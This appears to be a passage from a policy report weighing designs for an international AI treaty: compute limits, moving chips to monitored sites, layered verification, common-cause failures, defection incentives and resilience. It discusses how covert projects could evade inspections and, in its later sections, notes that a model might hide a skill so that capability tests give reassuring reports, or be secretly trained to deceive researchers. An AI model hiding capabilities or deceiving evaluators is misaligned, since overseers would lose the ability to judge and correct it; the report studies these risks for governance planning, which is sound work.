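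Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips could run for a year before anyone stopped it. A danger point of 10^28 FLOP is about 32 times the computation the cluster could do in that time. Better methods would close that gap in about 3.2 years if their efficiency improved threefold each year, or about 1.3 years if it improved 16-fold each year.

Chips are becoming more efficient too. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the work a chip does per watt grows 1.6-fold each year. After three years, a site using the same amount of electricity could hold about four times as much computing power. If training methods also became three times as efficient each year, the site could train about 110 times as many models of a given capability as it could at the start. But the owner would have to replace the chips with new ones, which chip tracking might prevent.

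Short training runs also leave less time for someone to report them. If each member of a 100-person project again has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, there is a 72% chance that nobody does so during a 117-day run. If the same people first spend a year building the site, the chance that nobody reports the project before the run ends falls to 27%. Investigators should therefore look for construction and unusual chip purchases rather than wait for training to begin.

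A covert project might not need to train anything. At the rate given earlier of 50 copies for every eight H100s, 10,000 chips could run 62,500 copies of a stolen model. Planners should estimate the danger from running stolen models separately, because limits on training don't affect it.

### Moving chips to declared sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require countries to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites within 120 days. They chose 16 partly because a cluster that small would take two years to reach the treaty's training limit and because looking for smaller clusters would be harder and affect more ordinary people.

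Most large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters would move to shared facilities, and their owners would use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. Countries would update their chip registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction, so nobody could hide a chip by claiming to have thrown it away.

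Consolidation would disrupt companies and universities. Governments would have to pay for new space, transport and inspectors, and might also have to compensate owners. If 1% of the 20.2 million chips are in small clusters, buying them all at the 2025 price of an H100 would cost governments about $6.3 billion, which large countries could afford under a treaty.

The intrusion could be harder to accept than the expense. Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring could infringe on privacy if it extends to consumer hardware, and create security risks if it extends to military data centres. Scher and colleagues want chips in known places partly so that other countries can disable them if a government breaks the treaty, but a government might reasonably hesitate to make its own chips easier to attack.

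The 120-day deadline also conflicts with the timetable in the draft's appendix. Under that timetable, authorities would register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would finish registering the smallest clusters only in the second year. By then, someone with just under 100 chips could have completed about six training runs of 10^24 FLOP. The same cluster would need more than 30 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the delay matters mainly if danger begins close to the treaty's limit.

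Starting with the largest clusters is sensible because a few sites hold most of the chips, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a staged process gives states more opportunities to hide chips. Police can use sales records and interviews to find a company's undeclared cluster. They are much less likely to look for one that belongs to their own government, so other countries would have to rely on intelligence, informants and inspections.

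### Destroying chips

Breakout time is how long an actor who decides to break a rule needs to reach the forbidden result. Moving chips to declared sites makes a breakout easier to see and stop, but doesn't make it much slower. Suppose a government with a million declared chips already has the code and data it needs, and expels the inspectors. It could reach 10^26 FLOP in little more than a day and 10^27 in 12 days. Other governments would notice immediately but might not agree on a response in time.

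Governments could make breakout much slower by destroying the chips and dismantling the industry that makes them. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure. Destroying only the chips would achieve much less, because a factory that makes a million chips a year could replace 10,000 of them in under four days.

Giving up 20.2 million chips would cost about $630 billion at the 2025 price of an H100, not counting the factories and services people would lose. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can keep using existing models. They think strong inspections would be enough if governments were willing to enforce the treaty. They also consider banning only the production of new AI chips, which would reduce smuggling but give up the benefits of those chips. Inspectors would still have to check that factories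 were obeying the ban.

Another weakness of destruction, which money can't fix, is that governments can destroy only the chips they find. If every country destroyed its declared chips and one secretly kept 10,000, that country might own the most powerful AI cluster in the world. A government that suspected a rival of doing this would have good reason to keep its own chips. Destruction therefore needs an even more thorough search than consolidation does.

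A less drastic option from Scher and colleagues is to place important AI hardware in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if the owner left the treaty. People could keep using the chips, but the owner would have to trust the host country not to seize them for other reasons.

### Checking in several ways at once

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent kinds of verification: security features in chips, devices that intercept data travelling between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each would be designed to check whether chips are being used as declared and whether anyone has undeclared chips.

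If three of these methods each have a 50% chance of missing a hidden cluster, and their failures are independent, there is a 12.5% chance that all three miss it. The real chance could be much higher, because one cause can make several methods fail. For example, a small, loyal team would produce fewer whistleblowers and give interviewers fewer people to question.

Baker and colleagues also point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 99% of cheating at declared sites but only 40% of hidden clusters, a sensible cheat would build a hidden cluster, and better sensors at declared sites wouldn't change that. A cheat might also combine a little unreported work at a declared site with a small hidden cluster. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each kind of cheating at half the overall threshold.

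Their system is meant to detect the use of thousands of chips for several months, partly because looking for smaller projects would intrude on more people. At the speed assumed above, 2,000 chips running for 90 days would perform 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15 times the limit set by Scher and colleagues. The system could therefore work as intended and still miss serious breaches of the draft treaty. It would be much better suited to enforcing the 10^27 FLOP bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, because a project would need about 130,000 chips to reach that level in 90 days.

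Leaving small clusters alone would cost less than moving them all, but much of the technology isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers have done substantially more research. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, though nobody knows how well they would work.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could enforce a fixed limit indefinitely as chips and methods improve. They would use verification to understand the newest AI capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. Scher and colleagues think defences would probably come too late against some threats, such as biological weapons, so they accept the burden of looking for clusters of only 17 chips.

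## Combining the designs and testing the whole plan

Governments could search for hidden chips for years and still miss some, so a plan shouldn't rely on the search alone. Combining designs helps only if no single unseen event can defeat them all. The table shows how well each of the five designs works against the four ways of missing danger. A design holds if it still works, weakens if it gives only some protection, and fails if it gives none.

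| Design | Tests understate the danger | A company uses a model before outsiders hear of it | Someone hides a whole project | Better methods make small training runs dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default-deny licensing | Weakens: officials may approve a model after a falsely clean result | Holds if developers need approval before training | Fails: nobody applies | Weakens: dangerous runs can become too small to need a licence |
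| Affirmative safety burden | Weakens: an unclear result counts against the developer, but a clear and wrong one doesn't | Holds if developers must make their case before training | Fails: officials don't know whom to ask | Weakens: small runs may be exempt |
| Fixed limit | Holds: nobody has to judge the model | Holds: the limit covers unreleased models too | Fails: nobody measures the run | Weakens: the margin shrinks |
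| Research ban | Holds: the ban doesn't depend on tests | Weakens: a company can do forbidden research in private | Weakens: experts and money are harder to find, but work can continue | Weakens: new methods arrive more slowly, but still arrive |
| Chip limits | Holds if licence renewals don't depend on tests | Holds: the limits work inside the company | Weakens: new chips are restricted, but old and foreign ones may not be | Weakens: a permitted group of chips can do more |

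No design holds against hidden projects or better methods. Adding a safety burden to a licensing system improves decisions about declared projects but does nothing about hidden ones. A fixed limit and a research ban make a better pair. The ban makes the limit's margin last longer and gives some protection against hidden projects, but a secret laboratory with a much better method would defeat both.

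A planner also has to decide what happens if nobody reports anything. For example, the training limit could fall by two-thirds every year unless overseers agree that methods haven't improved. If they overlook an improvement or can't agree, the limit still falls. But a three-year deadlock would cut the limit to 1/27 of its original value even if methods hadn't improved. The limit would also fall too slowly to keep up if methods improved 16-fold each year.

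### When one cause defeats several safeguards

Suppose licences, chip limits and inspections of declared sites would each miss a dangerous project 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2^3).

Now suppose hidden chips account for half of each safeguard's failures. There is a 10% chance that the project has hidden chips, in which case all three safeguards fail together. Otherwise, each fails independently about 11.1% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 20%. Then

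chance that all three fail = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111^3 ≈ 10.1%

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The plan is more than 12 times as likely to fail, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. Some improvements help much more than others:

| Change | Chance that every safeguard fails |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1% |
| Add a fourth safeguard that hidden chips also defeat | 10.0% |
| Halve the chance that the project has hidden chips | 5.1% |
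| Add an independent safeguard that fails 50% of the time | 5.1% |
| Add an independent safeguard that fails 20% of the time | 2.0% |

A whistleblower programme that misses half of all projects could therefore be worth more than another excellent way to monitor declared chips. It would help somewhat less than the table suggests, because people who hide chips carefully probably choose their staff carefully too.

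To find shared causes, a planner can list the chips, people, tests and political decisions that each safeguard relies on, and look for anything that appears more than once. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, several safeguards rely on cooperation between the United States and China. If the two countries fell out, either could refuse every medium-sized training run, which would be safe. But either could also block inspections of suspected sites, making unlawful training easier to hide, and emergency cuts to the training limits would expire after 30 days.

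### The first weak point in MIRI's treaty

MIRI's draft treaty lets people keep running existing models on the assumption that these can't do much to advance superintelligence. METR's findings at Anthropic make this assumption hard to defend, and it has probably become the first in the treaty to fail. If governments adopted the draft unchanged, data centres could legally run models able to do prohibited research, and inspectors would have to notice what the models were working on.

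One fix is to monitor how people use the models. Many AI companies already look for users who want help with biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough this monitoring is, or whether it would work as well with more capable models. Monitoring would also expose a lot of work by ordinary programmers.

Another repair is to let data centres run only older models on an approved list. Inspectors could check this by comparing files, without reading anyone's conversations. This repair depends less on somebody noticing danger, but people would lose the newest models, including the best coding assistants. Even then, the 16 H100s that anyone may keep unmonitored could run about 100 copies of a stolen research model.

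The draft also has a fallback. If its technical agency decides it can't verify what some chips are doing, the owners have to switch them off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would be effective, but people could lose much of the AI they already use. The agency would also have to admit that its methods weren't good enough.

Officials might struggle to tell how much research the permitted models could do. METR's assessment took 11 weeks of access to a company doing frontier research, which no company could legally do under the treaty. Before the treaty starts, governments should therefore measure how much existing models speed up research, and use the results to decide which models to approve.

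The next weak point is the search for hidden chips. The draft lets the United States or China veto any inspection of a suspected site, and it allows at most 20 such inspections in each country per year. If a country had 1,000 buildings that could each hold a cluster of 100 chips, 20 random inspections would have a 2% chance of reaching any particular building, so inspectors would need good leads.

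The veto matters more than the cap. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a requested inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. A similar rule would repair the AI treaty, but the United States and China would each have to accept surprise visits to military sites, which may be harder for them than accepting any limit on training.

Officials could estimate how many clusters they are missing by comparing two independent searches, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose American intelligence finds 40 undeclared clusters in other countries, Chinese intelligence finds 30 in the same countries, and 20 are on both lists. The two lists together contain 50 different clusters. The Americans have found two-thirds of the clusters on the Chinese list. If they have also found two-thirds of all clusters, there are 60 in total, so about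 ten are still missing.

The estimate will be too low if some clusters are much better hidden than others, which seems likely. The draft has both countries run their own verification efforts, but the technical agency would give them all its information. Each country would need to record its findings before seeing the agency's, or the searches wouldn't be independent.

### The first weak point in Keep the Future Human

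The first assumption to fail in Aguirre's plan is that someone can predict, before training, which tier a system belongs in and therefore which approvals it needs. If systems can be dangerous below the cap of 10^27 FLOP, safety depends on that prediction.

This would be fairly easy to fix, because developers would already have to report every run above 10^25 FLOP. Regulators could require approval for all of these runs, whatever their predicted tier. To learn how often predictions fail, officials could test each model after training and count those that belong in a higher tier than predicted. Misleading tests would make the count too low, so a low count wouldn't prove that the predictions were good.

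Hidden chips are a problem here too. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Aguirre's plan tracks chip production and registers where chips are, but has no measures for finding hidden ones. *A Narrow Path* includes satellite, aerial and power monitoring but no whistleblower protections. At the speeds assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden H100s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only four months to reach 10^26, so the gap matters most if danger begins well below the cap. Aguirre's plan could adopt the search methods and more of the surveillance in MIRI's treaty.

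The plan's limit on running models is 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. That is enough to run about 625,000 copies of the research model in the earlier example. If the limit applies to each copy separately, it doesn't restrict the number of copies. To prevent automated research, regulators would need a much lower limit on the combined speed of all copies.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

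When designs are combined, the benefits lost under each one overlap, because licensing can't take away a model that a training limit already forbids. The surveillance overlaps less. Under MIRI's treaty, officials could examine training code and data, track chip sales, interview researchers, follow their careers and place American and Chinese auditors inside some organisations. If the treaty also controlled how people used existing models, officials might see what users ask those models.

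Each of these powers has some precedent, but together they would give governments a detailed picture of who works on AI and what they do. If better methods let smaller groups build dangerous systems, governments would also have a reason to watch more people. The leading companies employ only a few thousand researchers, but Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI conferences attract about 70,000 people and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI.

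Scher and colleagues answer that unrestricted development would concentrate power more, but Barnett and Scher's ratings from earlier in 2025 only partly support this. They rate the risk of a harmful, lasting concentration of power or values as high for an American national project, but as medium for both a halt and today's light regulation. The ratings are rough, and two risks rated "medium" may differ a lot, but the ratings don't show that a halt carries less of this risk than light regulation.

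The treaty would itself concentrate power in the United States and China, which could at first amend it by agreement between themselves. Other countries could recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years, but they couldn't vote. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment.

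Scher and colleagues suggest narrow powers, multilateral control and transparency as protections. Planners could also set different defaults for different powers. The power to monitor chips could continue until governments agree to end it, while powers to follow or question individuals could expire unless legislatures renew them.

### Why a country might defect

Even a government that wants the treaty to succeed may break it if it thinks a rival is cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

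Suppose leaders expect a loss of 100 if their rival builds superintelligence alone, 80 if both countries race, and nothing if neither builds it. Let L be the loss they expect from building it alone, and q the chance that the rival is cheating. Complying is better if

100q < 80q + L × (1 − q)

| What leaders expect from building superintelligence alone | When they comply |
|---|---|
| A loss of 40, because they could easily lose control of it | If q is below two-thirds |
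| A loss of 10 | If q is below one-third |
| A gain of 20 | Never |

Inspections help by reducing q, and evidence about the danger helps by increasing L. If leaders expect to gain from building superintelligence alone, other countries must be able to stop them.

The treaty draft allows this. Its members would normally start with measures such as sanctions, but as a last resort they could sabotage AI projects, seize chips or bomb data centres. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review such an attack, possibly only afterwards. A mistaken accusation could therefore start a war, and a threat to bomb data centres is least believable against a country with nuclear weapons.

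Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as low under a halt and high in a standoff based on threats of sabotage. But the treaty ultimately relies on similar threats. Agreed rules and inspections should make attacks rarer, though the low rating seems to assume that countries mostly comply.

Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which the United States and China could install off switches in each other's clusters. This would make it harder for either country to use its declared chips after leaving the treaty, but wouldn't affect hidden chips. Aarne and Petrie conclude from a simple model that agreements based on chip guarantees could be stable under reasonable assumptions. But the model gives countries only two choices, while real governments can also cheat a little or delay.

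### Preparing before there is political will

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet want such a treaty. They describe a gradual path that begins with a declaration by the United States and China, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. The two countries would then share information about their AI systems and notify each other of large training runs, with binding limits coming later.

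*The Scramble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that there will be much less time. It compares the start of a superintelligence crisis to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which about 15 people made the main decisions over 13 days. Officials would have to use whatever they already had. They couldn't train hundreds of inspectors or develop a secure chip in 13 days, but they could use an existing chip register and a treaty text that government lawyers had already checked. The register and treaty text are worth preparing even if the full plan never gets enough support.

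*Introducing Plan A* describes a year-by-year scenario up to 2040 in which the United States makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. It is meant as a minimum standard for judging other proposals. A planner could also stress-test the plan by changing one good decision at a time. If one late law or lost election leads to catastrophe, the plan depends too much on that decision.

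### The case for resilience and better detection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for a very different approach in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take time to change. They doubt that AI will leap suddenly to uncontrollable superintelligence, and they warn that keeping AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. They mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand and recover from harm.

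The best argument for resilience is that much of it works without detecting the danger. If a hospital fixes a flaw in its software, attackers can't exploit it, whether they use a licensed model, a stolen one or one from a covert project. Resilience therefore gives some protection against hidden projects, which none of the five designs handles well. It needs no treaty and little surveillance, and stronger defences against hackers and pandemics would be useful even if AI proved harmless.

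Better detection could help too. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers how the United States could run a national project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive areas. The project's technical teams would report to its leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective computation (a measure that also counts better methods) rose by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. Only the last trigger requires somebody to notice danger. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying an American intelligence system that, in its first year, cut the time warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

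Faster and more frequent reports would shorten the detection lag. But the reports from all three triggers rely on similar tests, so a model that hides a skill could produce reassuring reports every time, which is another common-cause failure. Besides detection, Hastings-Woodhouse would require a safety case at each checkpoint and give a board the legal power to refuse new training.

MIRI's main reply to the case for resilience is that defences would not keep up with some attacks. Barnett and Scher think biological weapons are much easier to develop than to defend against. Scher and colleagues add that even where defenders eventually win, attackers may have the advantage for a while. For example, AI might learn to attack essential computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them all. They also expect superintelligence to make new kinds of attack possible.

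A pandemic shows why speed matters. The international target for getting a vaccine ready against a new disease is 100 days. If infections double every four days, one case becomes about 34 million in that time. But some defences, such as better air filters in schools and offices, could slow an outbreak before anyone had noticed it.

MIRI's reply is convincing for attacks that could kill millions of people before defenders respond, but weaker for cyberattacks that companies can recover from. Resilience is least likely to be enough against a superintelligence that people can't control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system will appear, so the disagreement is mostly about what AI can become. Planners who are unsure can fund both approaches, and MIRI's own staged plan includes joint protection for critical infrastructure.

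### Deciding when to relax the rules

Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions for lifting their restrictions open, but suggest some such as these:

- Research on making AI pursue the goals people intend has a years-long record of solving its problems.
- Experts agree that the resulting methods would work on superintelligence.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
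- A globally monitored project can continue development cautiously.

World leaders might also require progress on mass unemployment and concentrated power. All these conditions need positive evidence. Years without an incident wouldn't be enough, because the plan has to work even though people may miss danger.

Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a secret project exists, and that if it does, they have a 10% chance per year of discovering it. If they find nothing for ten years, the probability that the project exists falls to about 26%. If their yearly chance of discovery is only 1%, that probability falls to about 47%. Officials therefore need to know how good their searches are before they can learn much from finding nothing.

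A strict limit also makes evidence of safety harder to get, because researchers can't study the models it forbids. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in very capable systems, where a failure might be irreversible. Years of success with small models would therefore be encouraging but incomplete evidence that more capable ones are safe.

Officials could use the treaty's exceptions to allow somewhat larger training runs, one at a time, at a single monitored site. Before each run, researchers would write down what they expected the model to be able to do and how they expected it to behave. Outsiders would then compare these predictions with the results. An unexpected skill would count against the researchers even if it seemed harmless. The researchers would also need to show that they could identify models that others had secretly trained to deceive them, since a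 deceptive model could make a wrong prediction look right.

Each permission should expire unless officials renew it. The model's weights should stay at the site until outsiders finish their review, because nobody can recall copied weights.

Under MIRI's draft, either the United States or China could veto a looser limit, so one unconvinced government could keep the restrictions in place. That suits people who fear undetected danger, but the restrictions could seem endless to anyone who thinks the danger is small. Planners should therefore state in advance how many years of success they want, how accurate the predictions must be and who will judge them. Otherwise, supporters and opponents of the restrictions could keep disagreeing about whether there is enough evidence to loosen them.
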